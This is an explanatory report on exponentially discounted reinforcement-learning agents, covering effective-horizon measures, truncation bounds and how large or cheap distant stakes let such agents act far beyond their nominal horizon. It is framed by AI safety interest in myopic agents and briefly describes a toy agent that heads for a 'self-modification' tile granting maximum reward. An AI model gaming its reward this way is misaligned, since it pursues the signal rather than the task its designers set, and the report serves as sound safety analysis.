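# The effective planning horizon of exponentially discounted agents, and when large stakes overcome it

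## Discounted reward and the agent that maximises it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most agents multiply the value of a reward by a constant below 1 for each step they must wait for it. This is called exponential (or geometric) discounting, and the constant, written γ (gamma), is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step, 8.1 after two and about 3.5 after ten. Because the weights fall so fast, people often say a discounted agent has an "effective planning horizon", usually 1/(1−γ) steps, and treat later rewards as if the agent ignored them.

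Some AI safety researchers have looked to short-sighted agents as a route to safe AI, since an agent that never gives up reward now for reward later seems to have little reason to wait for a better opportunity. Whether a discount factor makes an agent this short-sighted is mostly a matter of arithmetic, which needs only a few definitions.

### Steps, rewards and the return

In the standard setting, an agent and an environment interact in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives a short example. The agent starts in state 65, takes action 2, receives 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives −4 and returns to state 65. It takes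 action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state can have different results because the model allows both the reward and the next state to depend on chance.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, a map from states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The yardstick for policies is the return, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

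G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. For the three rewards in the example, with γ = 0.9, the return is 7 + 0.9 × (−4) + 0.81 × 5 = 7 − 3.6 + 4.05 = 7.45. The return can also be computed backwards. At the last step it is 5, one step earlier it is −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and at the first step it is 7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 7.45 again. So the return at any step is the reward at that step plus γ times the return at the next, and most learning algorithms use this relation.

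With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, 8. With γ = 0, it is 7, because the later rewards of −4 and 5 have zero weight. Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls an agent with γ = 0 completely myopic.

Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A 10% chance of a reward of 100 therefore counts as much as a certain reward of 10 on the same date.

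A step has no fixed length in seconds. It might be a tenth of a second for a robot arm and a whole move for a chess program. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that γ is part of the objective, not the physical sampling interval. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes ten steps a second multiplies the weight of a reward by about 0.35 for every second of delay, while a chess program multiplies it by 0.9 for every move, even if the move takes an hour.

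Changing γ can change which action is best, even in the same environment. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three routes. The first gives a reward of 2 per step after a short wait, the second gives 10 per step after a longer wait, and the third gives 11 per step after waiting one step longer than the second. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second route is slightly better than the third. With γ = 0.2, the first is best by a wide margin, because the larger rewards start too late to add much to the return.

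Raising γ does not always make an agent more willing to wait for a reward, because it gives more weight to later losses as well as later gains. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the other branch gives 8 at once. The agent takes the delayed branch when γ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Below 0.2, it discounts the gain of 50 too heavily to prefer that branch, and above 0.8, it gives too much weight to the loss that follows.

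### Discount factor and discount rate

Economists usually write the same weight, for a reward at time t, as e^(−ρt) and call ρ (rho) the discount rate. *Being serious about non-commitment*, a paper on planning under changing preferences, follows this convention. The discount factor γ equals e^(−ρ), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 0.105 per step, a factor of 0.5 to a rate of about 0.69, and a factor of 1 to a rate of zero. A patient agent therefore has a high factor and a low rate.

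Machine learning writers use the term "discount rate" less consistently. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use it for γ itself, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives it as an accepted name for γ. This causes little confusion when the symbol γ is present, but more in prose without it. For example, *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), defines a class of short-sighted agents as those with "a time discount rate of zero". To an economist, that phrase describes an agent that does not discount at all and values distant rewards as much as immediate ones. In the post, it means γ = 0, which describes an agent that ignores the future entirely. Another forum post,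 *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, uses "discount at 0" in the same sense. Readers therefore have to check whether a discount of zero refers to γ or to the economist's discount rate.

### Why designers discount

The oldest reason for discounting is to keep the sum of rewards finite. If an agent runs forever, a policy that earns 1 at every step and a policy that earns 2 both have infinite undiscounted totals, so the totals do not show which policy is better. With γ = 0.9, the first totals 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the second totals 20. More generally, if no single reward exceeds some ceiling R, the return cannot exceed R/(1−γ). If rewards can grow without limit, a γ below 1 does not by itself keep the sum finite, which matters a good deal later.

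Tasks that are sure to end do not have this problem. Researchers divide such tasks into episodes, which are stretches of interaction whose rewards are added up separately. A game of chess is an episode, so the designer of a chess-playing agent can set γ = 1 and the total reward will still be finite.

There is also a reading of γ as a chance of survival. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that one can justify exponential discounting by supposing that the agent dies with probability 1−γ at every step and does not care what happens afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the chance of still being there after ten steps is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.35, which is exactly the weight that discounting gives to a reward ten steps away. The two agents rank policies identically, provided nothing they do affects the risk of death. (That is a large proviso. An undiscounted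 agent that faced a real risk would gain by reducing it, whereas the discount factor is a constant in the formula and no action changes it.)

Learning gives a more practical reason. A learning agent does not know the return that will follow a state, so it keeps an estimate and revises it using the next reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It is efficient, but an error in one estimate spreads to the estimates for earlier states, multiplied by γ at each step back. After twenty steps, 12% of the error remains when γ = 0.9 and 82% when γ = 0.99. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) describes how a short horizon can steady early learning by limiting this spread of error, but may also leave the agent unable to solve tasks whose payoff comes late.

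A designer may choose a low γ for reasons unrelated to impatience. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) had learning algorithms estimate the values of states in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments and scored the estimates against the true values at γ = 0.99. When data were scarce, algorithms that ran with a lower γ often estimated those values more accurately than algorithms that ran with 0.99 itself. The γ in a training script is therefore weak evidence of how much the designer wanted the agent to care about the future.

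Sometimes, though, designers discount reward to make an agent impatient. If a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, an undiscounted agent has no reason to prefer leaving in 15 steps to leaving in 1,500. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* works through the discounted case with γ = 0.99, where an exit after 15 steps is worth 0.86 and an exit after 17 steps is worth 0.84. That small difference is enough to make the agent prefer the faster exit.

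None of these reasons is a considered judgment that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by exactly γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that the motives for a fixed discount factor have been practical, and that nobody had established that it suits general use, for instance as a model of human preferences. The paper derives discounting from seven axioms of rational choice. The resulting factor can vary with the state and the action, and can temporarily exceed 1 as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run.

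### Why the agent does not change its mind

An agent that discounts exponentially does not change its ranking of two future rewards as they get closer, which matters for long-range plans. If the rewards are due after m and n steps, their weights today are γ^m and γ^n. After k steps, with both rewards still ahead, each weight has grown by the same factor, 1/γ^k. This multiplies the discounted values of both rewards by the same positive number, so their order stays the same.

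This property is called time consistency, and other ways of discounting lack it. Skalse and Abate illustrate the inconsistency with a gym membership. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit a step after that gives 30. Their agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+t), a pattern that fits human behaviour fairly well. At first the agent values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it joins. One step later it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it doesn't exercise. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values the plan at 8.9 before joining and exercising at 11 one step later, so it joins and then exercises. With γ = 0.5 it values the plan at −1.5 and never joins.

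The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that the exponential rule is the only time-consistent one among rules that weight a reward only by how far off it is. Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to agents whose way of discounting changes with age. Time consistency can be a drawback for a designer who hopes that discounting will keep an agent focused on the present. If an exponentially discounted agent judges a distant reward worth a sacrifice today, it will keep pursuing that reward as long as nothing it learns changes the prospects.

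### The ideal agent and the trained one

So far "the agent" has meant an ideal one, which knows the probabilities, has all the computing power it needs and maximises the expected return exactly. A trained agent, by contrast, is the policy that a learning algorithm produces when γ appears in its formulas. It may fall short of the maximum, and it may have learned to pursue something other than the discounted return. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes the reward that the training environment gives an agent from what the agent is internally trying to maximise, and warns that short-sighted training may not be enough to produce short-sighted thinking.

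Until the discussion of training, "the agent" means an ideal agent, one that maximises discounted reward exactly. This is also the fairer way to test what a discount factor can do, because if γ fails to confine such an agent, poor training cannot be the cause.

With γ = 0.9, such an agent gives a reward 100 steps away a weight of about 0.000027, so a reward at that distance must be nearly 38,000 to match a reward of 1 now. Can a designer rely on such small weights to keep an agent from acting on the far future?

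## What "effective horizon" measures

People who rely on later rewards having such small weights usually cite the 1/(1−γ) rule of thumb, which *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives as an order of magnitude. For γ = 0.99, the rule gives 100 steps. But researchers use "effective horizon" and similar terms for several quantities, which range from 69 steps to more than 900 for the same γ. Most of these quantities depend only on γ and describe how fast the weights shrink. What later rewards can be worth also depends on how large they can be.

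### How fast the weights shrink

The figure 1/(1−γ) is the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … over infinitely many steps. For γ = 0.99 the sum is 100, but the first 100 steps account for only about 63% of it, and later steps account for the other 37%.

Another measure is the delay T at which the weight of a single reward falls to 1/e, or about 0.37. Solving γ^T = 1/e gives T = 1/(−ln γ), which is 99.5 steps for γ = 0.99. This is close to the total weight, 1/(1−γ) = 100, because −ln γ is close to 1−γ when γ is near 1, and many writers treat the two measures as the same. Their relative difference is larger under steep discounting. At γ = 0.5, the total weight is 2, while T is 1.44 steps.

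Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, consider a reward that grows in proportion to the time elapsed and that the agent can collect only once. The best time to collect it is exactly 1/(−ln γ), where −ln γ is the discount rate, so an agent with a rate of 0.05 waits 20 units. The same agent would collect a fixed-size reward at once, so how long it waits depends on the rewards as well as on γ.

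The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half, ln 2/(−ln γ), or 69 steps for γ = 0.99. That many steps also hold half of the total weight, because the weights from step T onward add up to γ^T/(1−γ), which is a fraction γ^T of the total, and γ^T is also the weight of a single reward T steps away. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* defines the effective horizon as the point that splits the total weight in half.

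*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that holds more than a chosen share p of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the same idea in terms of the fraction left over, ε = 1−p. For exponential discounting, this ε-horizon is ln ε/ln γ, rounded up. The choice of ε is mathematically arbitrary, but it changes the horizon considerably. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 69 steps for ε = 0.5, 459 for ε = 0.01 and 688 for ε = 0.001.

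*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) uses a different measure, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards can add at most a chosen amount, ε, to the return. This number depends on the largest possible reward, M. The paper also uses the name "ε-horizon time", but this report calls it the truncation horizon. Its ε is an amount of reward, whereas the ε of the ε-horizon is a fraction of the weight.

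| Quantity, in steps | Formula | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Delay at which weight falls to 1/e | 1/(−ln γ) | 9.5 | 99.5 | 999.5 |
| Half-life | ln 2/(−ln γ) | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |
| ε-horizon, ε = 0.01 | ln ε/ln γ | 44 | 459 | 4,603 |
| Truncation horizon, ε = 0.01, M = 1 | ln(M/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ) | 70 | 922 | 11,513 |
| Truncation horizon, ε = 0.01, M = 1,000 | same | 139 | 1,612 | 18,421 |

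### The theorem behind the rule of thumb

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and M. Split the return into the first T rewards and the rest:

G = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1)) + (γ^T·r_T + γ^(T+1)·r_(T+1) + …)

No reward in the second bracket exceeds M, so the bracket is at most M(γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …). Taking out the factor γ^T leaves 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ). Everything after the first T steps is therefore worth at most

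γ^T · M/(1−γ)

This holds for every policy in every environment whose rewards stay in that range. Kearns and Singh prove it on the way to a learning algorithm whose running time depends on the horizon, and they obtain their truncation horizon by setting the bound equal to ε and solving for T. (They assume that rewards are never negative, and note that adding a large enough constant to every reward removes the assumption.)

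With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the return cannot exceed 100, and rewards beyond step 100 can contribute up to 36.6 of that. Rewards beyond step 459 carry only 1% of the total weight, but together they can still add about 1 to the return, as much as the largest possible reward for the present action. By the Kearns and Singh formula, it takes 922 steps to bring the remainder below 0.01, about nine times the approximation T ≈ 1/(1−γ) given in their text.

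The bound depends on M. If M is 1,000, the rewards after step 922 can be worth up to 9.5, and the formula gives a horizon of 1,612 steps. Every tenfold rise in M adds another 230 steps. M is easy to forget because this growth is slow, but the formula can't be evaluated without it. For any T a designer picks, if M is large enough, the rewards after T can outweigh all the rewards before it.

Many papers drop M from the formula by fixing the scale of the rewards. Lattimore and Hutter write that after the effective horizon the agent stands to gain or lose at most 1−p, because they assume rewards between 0 and 1 and divide every return by the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes the same two assumptions and gets the same kind of guarantee. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives the bound as γ^L/(1−γ) for a cut-off after L steps, which assumes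 rewards of at most 1. These bounds are correct under their stated assumptions, but "at most 1−p" may not hold for an agent whose rewards have a different range.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't help with that. Dividing every reward by 1,000 makes the largest reward 1 and changes no decision, but it also shrinks an ordinary reward from 1 to 0.001. A remainder of 0.01 in the return, which looked negligible, now equals ten ordinary rewards. The size of the distant reward matters only relative to the near one, and that ratio is the same on any scale.

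Even with M fixed, the bound limits only how much of the return can come from later rewards. The agent's choice also depends on how much its actions differ in near-term reward. Suppose the exit of the maze is 100 steps away and holds the only reward, which is 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10 steps and gives the exit almost no value, but it still walks there because never reaching the exit is worth 0.

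*A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) replaces the infinite future with a horizon of (1/(1−γ))·ln(4V/ε) steps to simplify its proof, where V is the largest possible return. The paper states explicitly that this cut-off is irrelevant to the algorithm it studies, which uses the infinite horizon throughout.

Some agents have a real cut-off because their planner simulates only a set number of steps. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes an agent that plans six steps ahead as it explores a grid in search of a reward dispenser. The grid also contains a "self-modification" tile. Once the agent reaches this tile, everything it observes carries the maximum reward. The agent searches for the dispenser until the tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the tile. This search depth is also called the "planning horizon", but it is a computational limit that an ideal agent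 does not have, whatever its γ.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Treating γ as a survival probability makes it more intuitive that events at step 500 can still affect the choices of an agent with a horizon of 100 steps. In this reading, which Lattimore and Hutter offer, the agent has a probability of 1−γ of ending at every step instead of a discount, so γ^k is the chance that it is still running at step k.

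The average number of steps the process runs is the sum of the probabilities that each step happens, which is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). So the effective horizon is the average lifetime of an agent that has a constant probability 1−γ of stopping after each step.

An average lifetime is a poor guide to what the agent can ignore. With γ = 0.99, the process has a 37% chance of running past step 100 and a 0.7% chance of reaching step 500. An agent that maximises expected reward will give up something now for that 0.7% chance if the later reward is large enough. The horizon also stays the same distance away, so an agent that has survived 100 steps can expect, on average, another 100.

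*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the survival reading to calculate γ for an engineering plant. The controller acts once an hour, and the plant has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 hours. Solving γ^175,200 = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The average lifetime, 1/(1−γ), is about 491,000 hours, or 56 years, which is nearly three times the 20 years the engineer started from.

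Discounting is exponential only if the risk of stopping is the same at every step. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) shows that for any distribution of episode lengths, the right weight for a step is the probability that the episode is still running. If an episode is equally likely to last any whole number of steps from 1 to 10, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, then zero, whereas exponential weights never reach zero. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a constant γ may also be inaccurate where the risk of ending varies with the state.

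The equivalence does not explain where a particular γ comes from. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

### Steps and clock time

A horizon's length in time depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the 100-step horizon lasts 13 seconds for a program that acts 7.5 times a second and more than three months for one that acts once a day.

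The rate of 7.5 decisions a second comes from OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the system observes every fourth frame. OpenAI (2018) raised γ during training from 0.998 to 0.9997 and gave the half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes. For the same two values of γ, 1/(1−γ) is 500 and 3,333 steps, or 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes, so even for one system the horizon depends on the definition. The papers that introduced the learning algorithms PPO and Rainbow used half-lives of at most 0.5 and 4.4 seconds, respectively. An average Dota game lasts 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions, so even with γ at 0.9997, a reward at the end has a weight of only about 0.0025 at the start.

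*Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) trains an agent that allocates a repair budget once a year for 20 years. With γ = 0.3, its effective horizon is 1.4 years. Agents with γ of 0.3 or 0.1 produced quicker improvements that tapered off later in the period. A discount factor of 0.9 would give this agent a horizon of ten years, but would give the Dota system little more than a second.

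An agent's horizon in seconds therefore depends on how often it acts. If an engineer makes a robot act twice as often and leaves γ alone, the robot's horizon in seconds halves. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* shows that if γ stays fixed, the horizon in physical time shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. It proposes raising γ to the power of the step length to keep the horizon constant. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of controllers for a type of rocket engine, sets γ to 1 minus the step length divided by the desired horizon. A step of 10 time units and a horizon of 100 give γ = 0.9. If the step shrinks to 5, this rule gives 0.95, and the power rule gives 0.949.

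### The horizon a task needs

Hutter (2006) says in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a larger one. For instance, a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but clearly too short for chess. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* similarly objects that discounting replaces the arbitrary choice of a lifetime with the equally arbitrary choice of a time scale 1/(1−γ).

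The formula given with Hutter's remark seems to contain a slip. The introduction gives the effective horizon as approximately ln γ⁻¹. For γ = 0.95 this is 0.05 steps, and it falls towards zero as γ approaches 1, although according to the same introduction, the horizon grows to infinity. The reciprocal, 1/ln γ⁻¹, gives a sensible 19.5 steps. A later table in the paper has the correct half-weight horizon, ln 2/ln γ⁻¹, or 13.5 steps, and lists 1/(1−γ), here 20 steps, separately as the "quasi-horizon".

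The chess example fits a program that stops searching after five moves better than it fits an ideal discounted agent. If the only reward is 1 for a win, such an agent will play out a forced win 60 moves away, for the same reason that it walks to a distant exit. Hutter's general claim does hold for discounted agents when a nearer reward competes with the distant one. With γ = 0.95, an agent that can have 1 now or 2 after 20 steps takes the 1, and it would need a larger γ to wait for the 2.

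Any task with finitely many states and actions has a value of γ below 1 beyond which increasing γ no longer improves the best policy. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call this value the Blackwell discount factor. In the three-route example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the route with a reward of 11 per step starts one step later than the route with a reward of 10, so it is better when 11γ exceeds 10, or when γ is above 0.909. An agent therefore needs an effective horizon of just over 11 steps to choose it. This threshold depends on the task, and an agent's γ may be above or below it.

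Some other uses of the term have little to do with an agent's patience. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is about inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Its effective horizon is the horizon or discount factor that the researcher assumes when inferring the reward, which may differ from the expert's own.

The other comes from *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023), which measures how hard an environment is to learn. The paper starts from a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one with random play m times, and picks the action with the best average result. If there are A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is k + log_A m, for whichever k makes this smallest. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 81, it is 1 + 4 = 5, and the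 algorithm runs 3 × 81 = 243 trials, the same number it would take to try every sequence of five actions once.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed this effective horizon for 155 game and grid environments and found that it predicted better than earlier theoretical measures how much experience standard algorithms needed. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. In another example, every correct action earns a reward of 1, and moving all those rewards to the end of the episode does not lengthen the effective horizon, because random play still reaches them. They use γ = 1 throughout, so 1/(1−γ) is infinite. An environment with a short effective horizon in this sense is easy to learn, but the agent that learns it may still give full weight to rewards at any distance.

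## How large a distant reward must be to decide a choice

With γ = 0.99, a common setting for simulated robots, a reward of 1 that is a thousand steps away adds only about 0.00004 to the return. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) uses this figure to explain why discounted training may neglect the later stages of tasks that last up to 2,000 steps. But an agent compares rewards after discounting them, so a large enough distant reward can still decide the choice as long as its weight is above zero.

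### The break-even ratio

Suppose an agent can take a reward r now, or forgo it and receive a reward R after T steps. Both rewards are positive and certain, and the two options are otherwise the same. The first has a return of r and the second a return of γ^T·R. The agent therefore waits when

γ^T · R > r, or equivalently R/r > γ^(−T)

The left side of the second inequality is the stake ratio, the size of the distant gain divided by the near gain given up for it. The right side is the break-even ratio, at which the agent is indifferent. For any γ above 0 and any delay T, the break-even ratio is finite, so whatever r is, the agent will wait for a large enough R. The only exception is γ = 0, where later rewards have no weight and no R is large enough.

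With γ = 0.99, the break-even ratio is about 2.7 at a delay of 100 steps, 152 at 500 steps and 23,000 at 1,000 steps. So a reward five effective horizons away still decides the choice if it is more than 152 times the near one. A game might exceed that ratio by giving a reward of 1 for a coin and 200 for finishing the level. With steeper discounting, at γ = 0.5, the ratio for a delay of 1,000 steps is about 10^301, so a distant reward could decide the choice in theory but not in practice.

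Tannira and Bettencourt state the same condition in continuous time and allow the discount rate to change during the wait. With the steadily growing reward described earlier and a discount rate of 0.05, an agent choosing between collecting at time 5 and at time 40 waits until time 40, because the reward is then 8 times as large and the break-even ratio is only 5.8. Between time 5 and time 60, the agent collects at time 5, because the reward grows 12-fold but the break-even ratio is 15.6.

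### Reach

Solving the same inequality for T gives the longest delay at which a stake ratio still wins, which is its reach:

reach = ln(R/r) / (−ln γ)

For γ = 0.99 and a stake ratio of a million, the reach is 13.8/0.01005, or just under 1,375 steps, which is nearly fourteen effective horizons. Reach grows only logarithmically with the stakes. Multiplying the stake ratio by ten adds about 229 steps, whatever the initial ratio, and doubling the reach requires squaring the ratio. The table gives the reach in whole steps, rounded down.

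| Stake ratio | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 65 | 687 | 6,904 |
| 1 million | 19 | 131 | 1,374 | 13,808 |
| 1 billion | 29 | 196 | 2,061 | 20,712 |

When γ is close to 1, −ln γ is close to 1−γ, so the reach is roughly the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), multiplied by the natural logarithm of the stake ratio. The effective horizon is therefore roughly the longest the agent will wait for a reward 2.7 times as large as the one it could have now.

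The reward needed to outweigh a delay is always finite, but it grows without limit as the delay gets longer. An agent with γ = 0.9 won't wait 200 steps for a reward a billion times as large as one it can have now. A limit on the ratio of the distant reward to the immediate one therefore limits how long the agent will wait, unless the payoff keeps growing during the wait.

### Ten now or two hundred later

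*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* includes an example of a fork where the agent can take a reward of 10 immediately or get 200 after four steps. The delayed reward is worth 5.12 when γ = 0.4, so the agent takes the 10, but it is worth 12.5 when γ = 0.5, so the agent waits.

The paper says the agent switches to the larger reward at γ = 0.5, but its table lists only multiples of 0.1. Solving 200γ⁴ = 10 gives a switch at γ ≈ 0.473, where the effective horizon is 1.9 steps. An agent with an effective horizon of less than two steps can therefore give up 10 for a reward of 200 four steps away. At γ = 0.5, the larger reward must be at least 16 times the smaller one to justify a four-step wait, and it is 20 times as large. That ratio justifies a wait of up to 4.3 steps, so the agent would take the 10 if the 200 were five steps away.

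The larger the jackpot, the lower γ can be with the agent still choosing to wait. Even with γ = 0.1 and an effective horizon of 1.1 steps, the agent waits if the jackpot is more than 100,000.

The agent becomes harder to distract once it has set out. With γ = 0.5, any offer above 12.5 would keep it from leaving the fork. Stopping it one step later would take an offer above 25, and over the next two steps the threshold would rise to 50 and then 100.

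### Lasting gains, repeated costs and long odds

Few choices set a single reward against a single later one, but comparing returns works for other patterns too.

If the distant reward R arrives at step T and at every step after that, its return is γ^T·R/(1−γ), so the break-even ratio is multiplied by 1−γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth more than a single reward of 1 now, even if the recurring rewards start 458 steps from now.

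An agent may also give up a reward r at every step while it waits, rather than only once. The discounted value of the lost rewards is r(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = r(1−γ^T)/(1−γ). Dividing this by r·γ^T gives the break-even ratio of the distant reward to r, which is (γ^(−T) − 1)/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 100 steps, the ratio is about 173, compared with 2.7 for a single sacrifice.

If the payoff comes only with probability p, its expected return is p·γ^T·R and the break-even ratio is γ^(−T)/p. With a one-in-ten chance, the reward must be ten times as large or, for γ = 0.99, 229 steps closer.

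| What the agent gives up, and for what (γ = 0.99) | Break-even ratio | T = 100 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, for one later reward | γ^(−T) | 2.7 | 152 | 23,164 |
| One reward, for a reward at every step from T on | (1−γ)·γ^(−T) | 0.027 | 1.5 | 232 |
| A reward at every step of the wait, for one later reward | (γ^(−T)−1)/(1−γ) | 173 | 15,120 | 2.3 million |
| One reward, for a 10% chance of one later reward | γ^(−T)/0.1 | 27 | 1,522 | 231,636 |

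The patterns can also combine, as in a model from Tannira and Bettencourt where an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. Suppose the familiar one pays 0.5 on every pull. The untried one pays either 1 on every pull or nothing ever, and one pull shows which. If the chance that it pays is 0.4, trying it lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. But there is a 0.4 chance of earning an extra 0.5 on every later pull, an expected gain of 0.2 per pull. The discounted value of that gain is 0.2γ/(1−γ), which is more than 0.1 whenever γ is above one third.

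So an agent with an effective horizon of just over 1.5 steps will give up some immediate reward for information, even though no reward is larger than 1. Tannira and Bettencourt show that at every γ above 0, the agent accepts some expected loss to try the unknown machine. The loss can be very small. With γ = 0.1, the agent tries the unknown machine only if the familiar one yields less than 0.426, barely above the 0.4 it expects from the unknown one.

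### Cheap preparations and ties

A large stake ratio does not require a large distant reward. The ratio is 1,000 whether the agent gives up 1 to get 1,000 or gives up 0.001 to get 1. Like rescaling, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, according to the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This assumes that the process never ends, since otherwise the agent might gain by making it last longer. The choice therefore depends on the difference in reward between the options. If one action gives a reward of 100 now and another gives 99.999, the near stake is 0.001.

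Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 receives a reward of about 100 per step. It can give up 0.001 now to pick up a key that will bring it an extra reward of 1 after 500 steps. The extra reward is only a hundredth of what the agent receives in a single step, but it is 1,000 times what the agent gives up. This exceeds the break-even ratio of 152, so the agent picks up the key. A modest reward far beyond the effective horizon can therefore decide what the agent does now, as long as the agent gives up almost nothing to prepare for it.

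The relevant delay is the time between the sacrifice and the payoff. If the agent can buy the key at any time, it will put off the purchase. Ten steps before the payoff, the break-even ratio is only 1.1, and the agent would pay up to 0.90 for the key. An agent can therefore follow a very long plan under steep discounting if the early stages require almost no sacrifice and the large sacrifices come late.

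The choice also depends on whether the agent must give up the near reward to get the distant one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the fork where the agent can collect both the 10 and the 200, in either order. Suppose collecting the 10 first delays the jackpot by two steps. With γ = 0.5, that order has a return of 10 + 200γ⁶ ≈ 13.1, while going straight to the jackpot and coming back for the 10 has a return below 13. So the agent takes the 10 first, then the jackpot. If the jackpot disappears before the agent can return from the detour, the choice is again between 10 and 12.5, and the agent goes straight to the jackpot.

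If two actions pay the same now, the near stake is zero and later rewards decide the choice at any γ above 0. In the thesis's simplest example, two moves each pay 1, but the first leads to another reward of 1 and the second leads to nothing. The agent prefers the first move however small γ is. As γ approaches 0, the agent ranks reward sequences in dictionary order, comparing the first rewards, then the second only if the first are equal, and so on.

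The thesis also proves that for almost all reward functions, exact ties do not arise, so the next expected reward alone determines the choice once γ is close enough to 0. "Almost all" here means roughly that rewards picked at random from a continuous range would tie with probability zero. However, designers do not pick rewards at random, and ties are normal in a maze or game with a reward only at the goal, because most moves have a reward of exactly 0.

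The thesis has a stronger result for tasks where every move is deterministic and only one state carries a reward. In these tasks, the best policy at every γ between 0 and 1 is to take the shortest route to that state. The result can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In the thesis's counterexample, one action reaches the rewarded state only half the time, and the best choice changes at γ = 0.5.

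### How high γ must be in a fixed problem

One can also keep the rewards fixed and raise γ. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best policies stop changing once γ passes a threshold called the Blackwell discount factor. The idea goes back to a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell, and Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that such a threshold below 1 always exists.

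The proof uses the fact that, from any given state, the return of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many values. Two policies can change order only at those values. Because there are finitely many pairs of policies to compare, no two policies change order once γ is above some threshold below 1.

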